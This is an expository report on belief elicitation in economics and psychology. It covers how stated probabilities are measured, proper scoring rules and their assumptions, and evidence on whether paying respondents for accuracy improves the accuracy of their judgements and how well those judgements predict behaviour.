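# Whether unpaid statements of prior belief predict behaviour, and what paying for accuracy changes

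## What does it mean to measure a belief, and what makes a measurement good?

Belief elicitation is the practice of asking people to state, as a number, how likely they think something is. Labour economists ask workers for the chance that they will lose their jobs in the next year, psychologists ask students how sure they are of an answer, and survey teams ask households what they expect prices to do. Usually the respondent gets a flat fee, course credit or nothing, so a careless number earns as much as a careful one. This report calls such an answer an unpaid belief (researchers call it "unincentivised" or "introspective"). Experimental economists often pay more the closer the answer is to the outcome or the truth, and an answer given on those terms is a paid belief. Researchers disagree about whether the payment is worth the trouble, partly because they mean different things by a good measurement.

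### Prior, latent, stated and inferred beliefs

A prior belief is what a person believes before receiving a particular piece of information or having a particular experience. The posterior is the belief afterwards. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) describes a laboratory task that shows the difference. An experimenter has two urns. One third of the balls in urn A are red, and two thirds of the balls in urn B are red. The experimenter picks an urn with equal probability and keeps the choice secret, so a participant's prior for urn A should be 1/2. The experimenter then draws a red ball from the chosen urn. Red is twice as likely to come from B as from A, so by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance of A falls to 1/3. If the experimenter puts the ball back and draws red again, it falls to 1/5. The 1/3 is both the posterior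 for the first draw and the prior for the second.

The starting 1/2 is an induced probability, meaning the experimenter set it and told the participants, so everyone knows what the correct report would be. Most beliefs of interest are ones people bring with them without having been told the probability, such as a worker's belief about the chance of a layoff or a traveller's belief about how often strangers are generous. The researcher has no known correct answer to compare these beliefs with.

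A person's latent belief is the unobserved belief that, in theory, guides their choices. Their stated belief is what they report when asked. An inferred belief is a researcher's estimate, based on the person's choices or on the information the person has seen. For example, in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2009) estimated players' beliefs from their opponents' past actions. Researchers want to measure the latent belief, but statements and inferences are only indirect evidence of it. Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2007) point out in *Eliciting Beliefs* that theorists who propose ways to recover the latent belief from a report stress that these methods need strong auxiliary assumptions or an adjustment to the report itself.

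People may not always have a latent belief to measure. Schotter and Trevino allow that people who aren't asked might never try to predict an opponent, and might play by a rule of thumb instead. In that case, asking them would create the belief it was meant to record. By contrast, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1974, in a passage that Manski (2004) quotes in *Measuring Expectations*, that a person bets on a team because he thinks it will win, and does not discover what he thinks by looking at his bets. Asking people what they believe makes most sense if beliefs come before choices in this way.

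### From a belief to a choice

An experiment by Molnár and Heintz, in *Beliefs about people's prosociality*, gives a simple case. One participant, the allocator, picks between two ways of dividing money with a partner. One leaves the partner 300 units and the other leaves 700, at some cost to the allocator. The partner does not see the choice, but may turn down whatever is coming and take a sure amount instead. Call the partner's belief that the return will be 700 *p*. The expected return is then

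700*p* + 300(1 − *p*) = 300 + 400*p*.

With a 70% belief in the high return, the expected payoff is 490 + 90, or 580. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, takes any sure amount above 580 and refuses any below it. Each choice is a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given the belief.

We can reverse the same calculation to infer a belief from a choice. Molnár and Heintz offered sure amounts from 300 to 680 in steps of 20 and looked for the point at which each person switched from waiting to taking the money. If a person switches at *S*, the implied probability of the generous return is *p* = (*S* − 300)/400. Someone who switches at 360 behaves as if they believe the generous return has a 15% chance. Because the amounts rise in steps of 20, the method cannot measure a belief more finely than about five percentage points.

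This inference depends heavily on risk neutrality. Someone who also holds the 70% belief but dislikes risk, so that the value she puts on money grows with its square root, would value the gamble at only about 562. A researcher who assumes risk neutrality would infer from her choices a belief of about 66%, and could not tell from those choices alone that the four-point gap came from caution rather than pessimism.

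Manski uses the ultimatum game to show that people with different preferences and beliefs can make the same choice. In the game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. Manski considered six types of proposer, combining either selfish or fair-minded preferences with one of three beliefs about which offers responders would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. A purely selfish proposer does so, for example, if he thinks the chance of acceptance is proportional to the share he offers. Economists often read an even split as a taste for fairness, but the offer alone cannot separate the selfish from the fair-minded. Manski's remedy was to ask people for their beliefs as well, which raises the question of whether their answers measure those beliefs well.

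### Five tests of quality

Researchers cannot observe a latent belief directly, so they compare the stated belief with other benchmarks. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) review the usual ones in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, and each has a weakness.

The most obvious test of a measurement is how close the reported belief is to the truth. This is easy to check with an induced probability, but if an experimenter announces that the chance is 30% and then asks for the chance, the participant only has to repeat the number. Experimenters can instead give people the information they need to work out the answer, as with the urns, but then a wrong report may reflect poor arithmetic rather than a poor method of asking. For beliefs that people bring with them, researchers compare reports with actual frequencies or outcomes. Survey teams can go back to respondents later. Economists have compared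 people's stated chances of living to 75 or 85 with who in fact died, as Manski (2017) recounts in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*. But beliefs can be wrong, so a report that is close to the truth may still be a poor measure of what someone believes. Schlag and colleagues note that the possibility of mistaken beliefs is a main reason for measuring them, and that two errors can cancel. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time, an overconfident person believes the chance is 90%, and the payment scheme leads her to report 80%. Her report is closer to the truth than her belief is, even though it misstates what she believes.

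Coherence can be tested without knowing the right answer. The probabilities of an event and its complement should sum to one, so a partner who gives the 700 return a 70% chance and the 300 return a 40% chance fails the test. Survey researchers use a looser test called face validity, which checks whether answers are internally consistent and sensible. Manski reports that adults usually do well when asked about well-defined events in their own lives, while American teenagers gave wildly inaccurate and sometimes contradictory figures for their chance of dying soon. Passing the sum-to-one test proves little, because a respondent who answers 50% to everything would pass. Failing it doesn't prove that the measurement is bad, because the latent beliefs themselves may not sum to one, in which case an honest report won't either.

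A researcher can detect noise by asking the same person the same question twice and checking whether the answers differ. This random error makes the link between beliefs and behaviour look weaker than it is. Repeating the question doesn't reveal consistent bias, because a person who always understates her belief by ten points can give the same answer both times.

The last two tests compare stated beliefs with behaviour. The first checks whether they agree with choices the person makes at about the same time, usually in the same experimental session. Schotter and Trevino treat this as a minimum requirement. If someone states a 70% chance of the 700 return and then takes a sure 500, they may have misstated what they believe, failed to best respond to it, or be strongly risk averse (square-root utility would not be enough). The choice alone does not show which explanation is right. Even when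 beliefs and choices agree, the choice may have influenced the stated belief. People may assume that others will act as they did, or report a low opinion of a partner to excuse their own selfishness.

The other behavioural test is whether a stated belief predicts later choices, which is what most users of surveys want it to do. In the 1960s the economist F. Thomas Juster asked American households for the chance that they would buy a car or an appliance within some months, on a scale from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. According to Manski, their answers were better predictors of who bought than answers to the usual yes-or-no question about intentions. This is encouraging, but the households were forecasting their own behaviour. A belief about inflation affects behaviour only through a decision, and the belief may change between the interview and that decision.

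### Accuracy is not predictive value

A method that does well on one of these tests need not do well on the rest, though researchers sometimes talk as if it will. In the earlier example, the partner may return 300 or 700. If 70% of allocators in fact choose the generous split, a receiver who believes the figure is 40% expects 460 and takes a sure 500, giving up 80 units on average. Her belief is wrong by 30 percentage points, yet anyone who knows it can predict her choice, while someone who uses the correct 70% will predict the opposite. Similarly, Molnár and Heintz found that receivers underestimated how generous allocators were and acted on the underestimate.

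In the reverse case, respondents look up the answer. Some people asked online for the national unemployment rate will search for it. Their answers will be exact, but may have nothing to do with the vague impression that guided them last month when they decided whether to leave a job. In the terms used above, the researcher asked for a prior and received a posterior. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) lists better beliefs among the possible benefits of paying, then asks students whether a researcher should want them. A researcher forecasting the weather plainly should, but better beliefs may spoil the measurement for one studying what voters or workers had in mind before the interview.

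How much an error matters also depends on the choice being predicted. When the alternative is a sure 500, people refuse the money if their belief is above 50%, so a person who believes 90% but reports 60% is still correctly predicted to refuse. When the sure amount is 580, the same misreport gives the wrong prediction. If everybody understates their belief by ten points, the reports still rank people correctly and correlate with behaviour as well as accurate reports would.

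Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief Elicitation*, compared unpaid answers with five payment methods in a simple two-player game. Unpaid beliefs were as accurate and coherent as paid ones, but paid beliefs better predicted the participants' own behaviour. Testing only accuracy and coherence would have missed this benefit of payment.

### Why economists pay and survey researchers do not

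Economists learn early to trust what people do over what they say. Manski looked for the evidence behind this distrust of stated expectations and found little beyond a 1946 attack on interviews with businessmen and some disappointing studies of consumer surveys in the 1950s and early 1960s. Those surveys had mostly asked for verbal assessments, such as whether a family expected to be better or worse off, so they were weak grounds for rejecting numerical probabilities. Economists still collected few numerical probabilities until the 1990s. In laboratory experiments, the same distrust led to a rule that participants' pay should depend on their choices, and often on the accuracy of their stated beliefs, because a large enough reward is supposed to outweigh whatever else they want, such as looking kind or getting home early.

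Psychologists usually pay a flat fee or give course credit. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), comparing psychology with economics in *Experimental practices in economics*, called the difference surprising. But some psychologists were testing payment for probability judgements in the 1960s, and some economists question the emphasis on incentives, including Ned Augenblick, whom Healy quotes as asking, "Why are we fetishizing incentives?"

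Survey researchers have a more practical reason not to pay for accuracy. They would first have to establish what happened, and a survey that asks a 55-year-old about living to 85 would have to wait thirty years to pay. Manski adds that surveys do not pay for truthful answers about income or health either.

Two opposed hypotheses lie behind these habits. The first is that unpaid answers are cheap talk, a game theory term for statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. On this view, people will give whichever number suits them. Andreoni and Sanchez found a clear case in *Do Beliefs Justify Actions or Do Actions Justify Beliefs?* Participants played a trust game, stated their beliefs about their opponent's actions, and then did a further task designed to reveal what they really believed. Those who had played selfishly and with some strategic skill misstated their beliefs to make themselves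 look better.

The second hypothesis is that people report their beliefs honestly when they lose nothing by it. Most people dislike lying, and a respondent with no stake in the answer has no reason to make one up. *Inflation expectations and behavior* (Armantier et al., 2015) gives this view some support. It compared the inflation forecasts consumers reported in a survey with the same people's choices in an investment experiment with real money. The two were correlated, and most respondents acted on their forecasts in ways that fit economic theory.

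Both findings can be true, because a consumer has little to gain by lying about inflation, whereas a player who has just kept the money has an obvious motive to believe that her partner would have done the same. Even people with no reason to lie may answer carelessly. Schotter and Trevino expect unpaid reports to be truthful only when the answer takes little thought to work out, and suspect that harder questions may need some payment. Schlag and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which half the participants said that without payment they would have reported different beliefs, often because another answer was easier to give.

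## How do payment rules reward a truthful report, and what do they assume?

A researcher who wants to pay for accuracy needs a formula that turns a report and an outcome into money. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a truthful report the highest expected score. The most obvious formula, which pays in proportion to the probability a respondent gave to what happened, rewards exaggeration. Suppose it pays $10 times that probability, and a respondent believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, she gets $7 when it rains and $3 when it stays dry, or $5.80 on average. If she says 100%, she gets $10 when it rains and nothing when it stays dry, or $7 on average.

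### The quadratic scoring rule

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known proper rule in 1950. Call the report *q*, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On a $10 scale, the respondent gets

10 × [1 − (*x* − *q*)²].

A report of 0.7 pays $9.10 if it rains and $5.10 if it does not. For someone whose true belief is *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Her expected pay is therefore

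10 × [1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²].

Her report does not affect *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on her belief. The last term is zero when she reports *q* = *p* and lowers her expected pay otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

Small changes in the report show why this works. Raising it from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 7.9 cents if it rains and takes away 12.1 cents if it doesn't. For someone who believes the chance of rain is 70%, that is an average gain of 1.9 cents. Each further step adds less if it rains and takes away more if it doesn't, so the average gain shrinks to zero at 0.70. Under the first formula, every step adds or subtracts the same ten cents, so a person who thinks rain is more likely than not gains on average by raising the report all the way to 100%.

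The expected-pay formula also shows how little a wrong report costs. With a belief of 0.7, the truth earns $7.90 on average, a report of 0.6 earns $7.80, and even a report of 0.5 earns $7.50. Economists describe such a payoff as flat near the truth. A respondent who likes round numbers, wants to sound optimistic, or would rather not think can therefore misreport and lose little money. So if an experiment finds no difference between paid and unpaid beliefs, the incentive may have been too weak to matter.

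Changing the formula does not solve this. Schlag and colleagues prove that any other well-behaved proper rule with the same highest and lowest payments gives a weaker incentive than the quadratic rule near at least one belief. The researcher can only raise the stakes, which puts more money at risk.

### Why cautious people report closer to one half

So far we have assumed that the respondent cares only about average pay. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example with payments ten times as large. An analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and says so gets 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25. If he reports 50%, he gets 75 whatever happens, which a sufficiently cautious analyst would prefer.

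Milder caution produces a smaller shift. Take a respondent who values the payment at its square root. She chooses *q* to maximise

*p*√(1 − (1 − *q*)²) + (1 − *p*)√(1 − *q*²),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] × √[(1 − (1 − *q*)²)/(1 − *q*²)].

For reports above one half, the square root on the right is greater than one, so her belief must be higher than her report. Solving for *q* gives a report of about 0.65 for a belief of 0.7, and about 0.83 for a belief of 0.9. The last column of the table shows the certain payment she would value as much as the gamble.

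| Belief | Report | Pay if the event happens | Pay if it does not | Average pay | Equally good sure payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 | $7.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | $8.78 | $5.78 | $7.88 | $7.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | $9.90 | $1.90 | $9.10 | $8.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | $9.71 | $3.11 | $9.05 | $8.89 |

With a belief of 0.7, she gives up about two and a half cents of average pay to narrow the gap between the good and bad outcomes from $4 to $3. The benefit to her is only about three cents, so flat payoffs weaken the temptation to shade a report as well as the incentive to be honest.

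The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that researchers pay so little that risk hardly matters. This respondent's best report would still be 0.65, because dividing every payment by ten divides all the square roots by the same number. Schlag and colleagues cite a proof that smaller stakes reduce the bias only for people whose relative risk aversion grows with the stakes. One experiment found that pattern, but very small payments also give people less reason to think.

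A researcher who knew that the respondent valued money at its square root could pay her $10 times the square of the score. The square and the root would cancel, so she would again do best by reporting her true belief. Researchers rarely know how a respondent values money, but they can estimate the distortion by first asking about events with known probabilities. If she reports 0.65 when the chance is 0.7, they read her later reports of 0.65 as beliefs of 0.7. When Theo Offerman and colleagues tried this in 2009, many participants reported 0.5 for a range of intermediate probabilities, and no correction can reveal which of those probabilities a participant who reported 0.5 believed.

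Liu and Saona show that if a rule with fixed money payments has to work for every degree of risk aversion in their model, it can't reward people for truthfully reporting how likely they think an outcome is. It can still reward them for truthfully naming which of two outcomes they think is likelier.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the prize and making the chance of winning it depend on the report. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith credited the idea to Leonard Savage, who later credited it to Smith. Hossain and Okui turned it into a general method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009).

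The respondent reports *q*. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter works out the squared error, which is (1 − *q*)² if the event happened and *q*² if it did not. A computer then draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The respondent wins $10 if her squared error is smaller than that number, and nothing otherwise. After a report of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09 if it rains, so she wins with a 91% chance. If it stays dry, she wins with a 51% chance. Given her belief, her overall chance is

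0.7 × 91% + 0.3 × 51% = 79%.

A report of 0.65 would lower her chance of winning to 78.75%. She receives either $10 or nothing, so shading her report cannot get her a safer amount in between. Whatever her attitude to risk, her expected utility rises linearly with her chance of winning, so she does best by maximising that chance. The payoff still changes little near the truthful report, since a report of 0.6 lowers her chance of winning by just one percentage point.

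The argument assumes that she combines her own belief about rain with the chances set by the computer, as in the sum above. Healy calls the general experimental evidence for this assumption "pretty negative", although he makes an exception for scoring rules.

The matching-probability method avoids that sum. It resembles Molnár and Heintz's list of sure amounts, which could not separate caution from pessimism, but it replaces the sure amounts with chances of the same prize. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, sets it out as 100 questions. With a $10 prize, the first offers a choice between $10 if it rains and a 1% chance of $10. The chance rises by one percentage point with each question, up to 100%. The respondent names the question at which she would switch from the bet on rain to the lottery. The experimenter then picks a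 question at random and gives her the option she chose for it.

If she believes the bet has a 70% chance of winning, she should switch at 70. If she says 60 and the experimenter draws row 65, she gets a 65% chance instead of the bet. If she says 80 and the experimenter draws row 75, she gets the bet instead of a 75% chance. A lie can never improve what she gets in any row, and because both options pay the same prize, risk aversion does not affect the comparison. The rule assumes only that she will not choose the option she likes less. However, its incentive is even weaker than that of the other two rules. A ten-point error matters only if the experimenter draws one of the ten or so rows between her report and her true belief, so its expected cost is about five cents, half the cost under the other rules.

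Neither method removes the effect of a dislike of unknown odds. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely may prefer a lottery with a stated 65% chance of winning to a bet on rain. Her switching point would then understate her belief. Healy warns that the proof of truthfulness can also fail for such people, depending on how they think about the random choice of row.

### Mean, median or mode?

The chance of rain is a single number, but a belief about a quantity, such as the share of students who will join a protest, is spread over many possible values. Someone who reports one number has to summarise that belief, and the payment formula determines which summary earns the most.

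If pay falls with the squared error, a respondent who cares about average pay should report the mean of her beliefs. If it falls with the distance between report and truth, she should report the median, because she gains by raising her report as long as the true figure is more likely to lie above it than below. If she gets a fixed prize for landing within a set distance of the truth, for example two points, she should place that band where it covers the most probability, which is usually around the mode, the most likely value.

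The formula that rewarded exaggeration about rain is the plain-distance rule applied to an outcome that can only be 0 or 1. The median of such an outcome is the likelier of the two values, so someone who believes rain is 70% likely does best by reporting 100%. A linear score is therefore not a proper way to ask for a probability, though it works for a median. A prize for landing within a band has the same limitation, but it needs no assumption about attitudes to risk, because the prize is fixed.

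Canen and Chakraborty (2022) show in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* that the choice of payment rule can reverse a finding. They imagine a person with a lopsided belief about a share, with a mode of about 14% and a mean of about 27%. If she then learns that the true figure is 17%, her mode goes up and her mean goes down. They apply this to an experiment in Hong Kong, where Cantoni and colleagues paid students for guesses within two percentage points of the share of participants planning to protest. Students who raised their guesses became less likely to protest, which seemed to show that people stay at home when they expect others to turn out. Canen and Chakraborty estimate that for more than a third of the students, the mean belief would have moved in the opposite direction from the reported one. If students act on their mean belief, the data could fit the opposite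 conclusion.

The criticism assumes that the students worked out which guess was most likely to win, but some may have just written down a figure that seemed typical. Still, the criticism identifies a weakness of unpaid questions. Canen and Chakraborty note that a rational respondent who is asked "how many people will attend?" without a reward could give the mean, the median or the mode. Careful wording may narrow the choice, and the three are equal if the belief is symmetric with one peak. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy's online guide for experimenters, recommends asking for the chance that one randomly chosen person did something, since that belief is a single number.

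### What the rules take for granted

All of these rules require the experimenter to find out what happened, and the respondent to trust that the experimenter will do so. The experimenter doesn't have to check every report. If the experimenter checks one in ten, reporting truthfully is still the respondent's best choice, but the expected cost of a wrong report falls to a tenth.

The rules also assume that the respondent has no other reason to care about the outcome. Suppose winning the prize is worth *w*₁ to her if the event happens and *w*₀ if it does not. Under both the binarized rule and the matching-probability method, her best report is

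*pw*₁ / [*pw*₁ + (1 − *p*)*w*₀],

which equals *p* only when *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the same (or when she is already certain). Imagine a player who will receive $10 if her partner cooperates, believes the chance is 70%, and values her total earnings at their square root. An extra $10 is worth √20 − √10, or 1.31, if he cooperates, and √10, or 3.16, if he does not. Her best report is 49%. She is hedging: the report makes her more likely to win the prize when she would otherwise go home with nothing. Experimenters can prevent this by paying for either the game or the report, chosen at random, or by asking about someone else's partner. Some participants do hedge when the opportunity is obvious.

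No payment schedule can fix the problem when money is worth more in one outcome than in the other. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and money would mean more to her if they could spend it together. If it would be worth twice as much, the formula gives a report of 18%, which would make her look more hopeful than she is. A manager who will never collect her reward if the firm goes bankrupt has a *w*₁ of zero, so she should report no chance of bankruptcy whatever she believes.

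Tsakas suggests asking about something linked to the outcome that the person has no separate reason to care about. Suppose the husband has an even chance of receiving a new drug or a placebo in a trial, and his wife does not know which. Researchers pay her for two reports: the chance that he got the placebo if he recovers, and the chance that he got it if he does not. Once it is settled whether he recovers, she has no reason to care which pill he took. If she reports 25% and 56.25%, Bayes' rule implies that she gives him a 10% chance of recovery on the placebo, which is her original belief. The method works in theory, but she has to work out two conditional probabilities, and the calculation assumes that she follows Bayes' rule.

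Respondents can sometimes control the outcome they are asked to predict. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, consider a student who answers a multiple-choice question and then reports the chance that she got it right. Suppose she thinks two answers are equally likely and knows that a third is wrong. If a correct answer earns $1 and her report earns up to $10 under the quadratic rule, an honest attempt earns her an average of 50 cents for the answer plus $7.50 for the report. She can get the full $10 by choosing the wrong answer on purpose and reporting a 0% chance of being right. The matching-probability method removes this incentive because it includes a bet on her being right.

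Finally, people have to understand the rule. Savage put this first in 1971 and recommended using vivid tables or graphs. Many experimenters now just tell participants that an honest answer gives them the best chance of winning, partly because explaining the binarized rule in detail has made reports less accurate in some experiments.

### When nobody can check the truth

Some questions have no answer that researchers can look up, such as how much pain a patient felt or what a policy would have done if a government had adopted it. Researchers can still compare people's answers with each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 ways of doing this. The simplest pays two people when their answers agree, but this discourages people from reporting unusual knowledge. A person who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely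 to be paid if she just writes "lynx", because her partner will probably write that.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is meant to reward uncommon answers as well. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric average of its predicted shares. A separate term rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of people admit to having cheated on their taxes, and everyone had predicted 30%. "Yes" scores log(0.40/0.30), or about 0.29, and "no" scores log(0.60/0.70), or about −0.15. The reasoning is that a person who has cheated treats her own case as evidence that cheating is common. She therefore expects other people to underestimate it, so she expects "yes" to score well.

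But a respondent does best by answering honestly only if the others do too, and the group may do at least as well by agreeing on false answers. The original method also needs a large sample, a fixed set of possible answers, and people with the same prior belief. In a 2014 experiment with a related method called peer prediction, online workers soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann cautions that this test favoured the flat fee because telling the truth took no effort.

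In most tests of the truth serum, researchers don't explain the formula and tell participants only that honest answers will earn them the most. This improves answers (people claim to recognise fewer made-up names, for instance), but the improvement may come from the assurance alone. Karger and colleagues provide better evidence for scoring against other people's answers. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to different payment schemes for a set of forecasts. Those paid for predicting what a team of highly skilled forecasters would say were more accurate than those not paid for accuracy, and about as accurate as those scored against the actual outcomes. They probably expected the skilled forecasters to be close to the truth, and ordinary survey respondents have less reason to expect that of one another.

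## Does payment make probability and confidence judgements more accurate?

Psychologists began testing this in the 1960s with tasks much like the urn example described earlier. There, three red balls in a row make urn B, the redder one, 89% likely. Someone who answers 75% has moved in the right direction, but not far enough. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) called this conservatism, and their participants usually showed it. Paid participants learned more during the experiment than unpaid ones, and their answers varied less from person to person.

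Phillips and Edwards tried three payment formulas. Estimates came closest to Bayes' rule under the linear formula, which rewards exaggeration, though it also produced a good deal of overestimation. Some of this gain probably came from two errors offsetting each other, because a conservative person who exaggerates for money can end up near the right answer. Of the two proper rules, the logarithmic rule, which scores people on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, reduced conservatism more than the quadratic rule did. Schlag and colleagues report that unpaid answers were the furthest from Bayes' rule.

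Payment also improved accuracy in a task that didn't require people to update their beliefs. William Wright and Mohamed Aboul-Ezz (1988) asked people to estimate facts such as average scores on the GMAT, the business school entrance test. According to Healy's summary of this literature, paid estimates were closer to the truth. Healy also cites two studies by the economist David Grether. In the 1980 study, payment brought judgements closer to Bayes' rule. In the 1992 study, some unpaid answers were incoherent because people treated an event as more likely than not but gave it a probability below 50%.

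Broader reviews are less encouraging. Hertwig and Ortmann examined ten studies from one psychology journal and concluded that payment usually improved performance where it made a difference, which leaves out the cases where it made none. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments on tasks ranging from memory to bargaining. The most common result was no change in average performance, although higher pay usually made answers less variable. They included many of the studies simply because they knew of them, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay, so their tally is only a rough guide.

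### When does extra effort help?

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by comparing a judgement to a product. Payment increases labour, meaning attention and effort, but how much that improves the answer depends on the task and on the person's "cognitive capital", meaning the skills and methods they already have. So payment should help if people are not already doing their best, if trying harder makes a difference, and if they know a method worth applying. People build these skills over days or years, so a $10 reward is unlikely to lead someone who has never met Bayes' rule to work it out during a one-hour experiment.

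In an accounting experiment by Libby and Lipe, the effect of paying for performance depended on the task. Participants studied 28 checks that a firm might use to prevent errors. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the top five performers. The second group worked about three minutes longer. They recalled 12.0 items, against 9.8 for the flat-fee group, but when asked to recognise the items on a list, they scored 16.3 against 15.8. Extra effort helps people search their memory, but it does little for recognition because people usually either recognise an item or don't.

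In an experiment by Awasthi and Pratt, the effect of payment on accuracy depended on skill. The experimenters paid some participants $2.42 for each judgement problem they solved. Paid participants took 5.7 minutes, compared with 4.2 for unpaid participants, but their error rate was only slightly lower, at 41% rather than 46%. Among people who scored high on a psychological test of "perceptual differentiation", the error rate was 21% with payment and 44% without, so the others can have gained little from their extra time.

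Effort can even make judgements less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which of 20 students had won honours, based on the students' grades, and gave some of them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right. Participants who could earn 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63% right.

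Larger payments may not overcome these limits. Camerer and Hogarth found that introducing a small incentive changed behaviour more often than raising a small incentive to a large one. More recent work supports their doubts about very large rewards. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) describes an experiment in which Enke and colleagues offered Kenyan participants roughly a month's income for good answers to four kinds of reasoning problem, one of which required combining a prior probability with new evidence. Participants spent longer on the problems but were only slightly more accurate, and on the prior-probability problem they improved only on the easy version. Lawson and colleagues tested six well-known biases and found that payment raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

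Very small payments may also be worse than none. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, warns that they can undermine people's own motivation to do well. In an IQ test that he ran with Aldo Rustichini, people performed worse with low pay than with either no pay or high pay. This is hard to reconcile with Camerer and Hogarth's finding that the first small incentive often matters most, but an IQ test may engage people's pride more than a clerical task does.

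### Can a flat fee do as well as a scoring rule?

Paying for accuracy can add little effort if unpaid participants are already trying. Joep Sonnemans and Theo Offerman tested this with a task in which people had to work to learn something before predicting it. They paid some participants by the quadratic scoring rule and gave others a flat fee. According to Schotter and Trevino, the two groups worked equally hard and made equally accurate reports. This agrees with Trautmann and van de Kuilen's result on accuracy.

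Despite these results, a stronger incentive might still improve accuracy, because the quadratic rule penalises small errors only lightly. Wilson (2024), in *Costly Beliefs in Elicitation*, argues that when an accurate belief takes effort to form, the extra reward for accuracy needs to be large.

A flat fee also differs from no payment. In a 2014 study, Glenn Harrison found complicated differences between hypothetical and paid reports of beliefs, but Healy notes that paying a flat fee largely removed them. A flat fee gives people no financial reason to be accurate, but they may feel that they owe the researcher some care in return, or may take a paid session more seriously. "Unpaid" answers from a volunteer and from someone with a $10 participation fee may therefore not be equally good.

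Wang (2011), in *Incentive effects*, found a clearer benefit from paying for accuracy. She asked experienced observers to predict what other people would do in two-player games with two options each. Observers who earned nothing for accuracy made worse predictions than those paid by the quadratic rule. Their predictions were still worse when she looked at the beliefs of groups, and when observers revised their predictions after seeing one another's. This suggests that the unpaid observers shared an error, because pooling several people's predictions should have removed much of the difference if payment only reduced random error. The paid observers gave more extreme probabilities, so the unpaid ones may have stayed too close to 50%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, cite Wang's result as evidence for paying, along with an experiment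 by Gächter and Renner in which payment improved predictions of how much others would give to a common fund.

Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich found in 2013 that probability judgements were, on average, closest to the truth when rewards were hypothetical and furthest from it when rewards were large. They asked participants for the probabilities of 30 events based on the roll of two dice, some much harder to work out than others. Participants faced hypothetical, small or large rewards under the quadratic scoring rule. Paid answers shifted towards 50%, as risk aversion would predict. But answers varied most in the hypothetical group.

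### Average error, noise and answers of 50%

Armantier and Treich's result shows why "more accurate" can be ambiguous. If a group of people judge the same event, their errors satisfy

average squared error = (error of the average answer)² + variance of the answers.

Suppose the right answer is 80%. Unpaid participants average 78%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while paid participants average 73%, with a standard deviation of 12. The unpaid average is two points off and the paid average is seven points off. But the average squared error is 404 in the unpaid group (4 + 400) and 193 in the paid group (49 + 144), so a typical paid participant is closer to the right answer. The unpaid answers are therefore better for estimating a population's average belief, though a researcher who needs each person's belief may prefer the paid ones.

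Reducing noise is useful in itself, which Healy calls "paying for power". If payment cuts the standard deviation of the answers from 20 points to 15, a researcher needs only 56% as many people to estimate the average equally precisely. A larger unpaid sample could achieve the same precision, and may cost less, but random error would still weaken the measured correlation between beliefs and choices. If that error has half the variance of people's true beliefs, the measured correlation will be about 18% weaker than the true one, however many people take part.

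Payment can also change how often people give a default answer. Healy cites two experiments (Massoni and colleagues, 2014; Burfurd and Wilkening, 2022) in which people without incentives defaulted to 50% or 100%. When Burdea and Woon compared a flat fee with two payment rules online, the flat fee produced the most answers of exactly 50%, but average accuracy did not differ among the three.

Someone who answers 50% may believe the chances are even, or may not know, or may just want to move on to the next question. Default answers like the last two do little damage when the right answer is close to 50%, and even make the method look accurate. But they can mislead when it is far from 50%. Suppose the right answer is 90%, and four fifths of respondents say so while the rest say 50% to get through the questionnaire. The average is 82%, which a researcher could mistake for mild pessimism across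 the whole group. Default answers can also make responses less variable, so a narrow spread doesn't always mean the measurement was careful.

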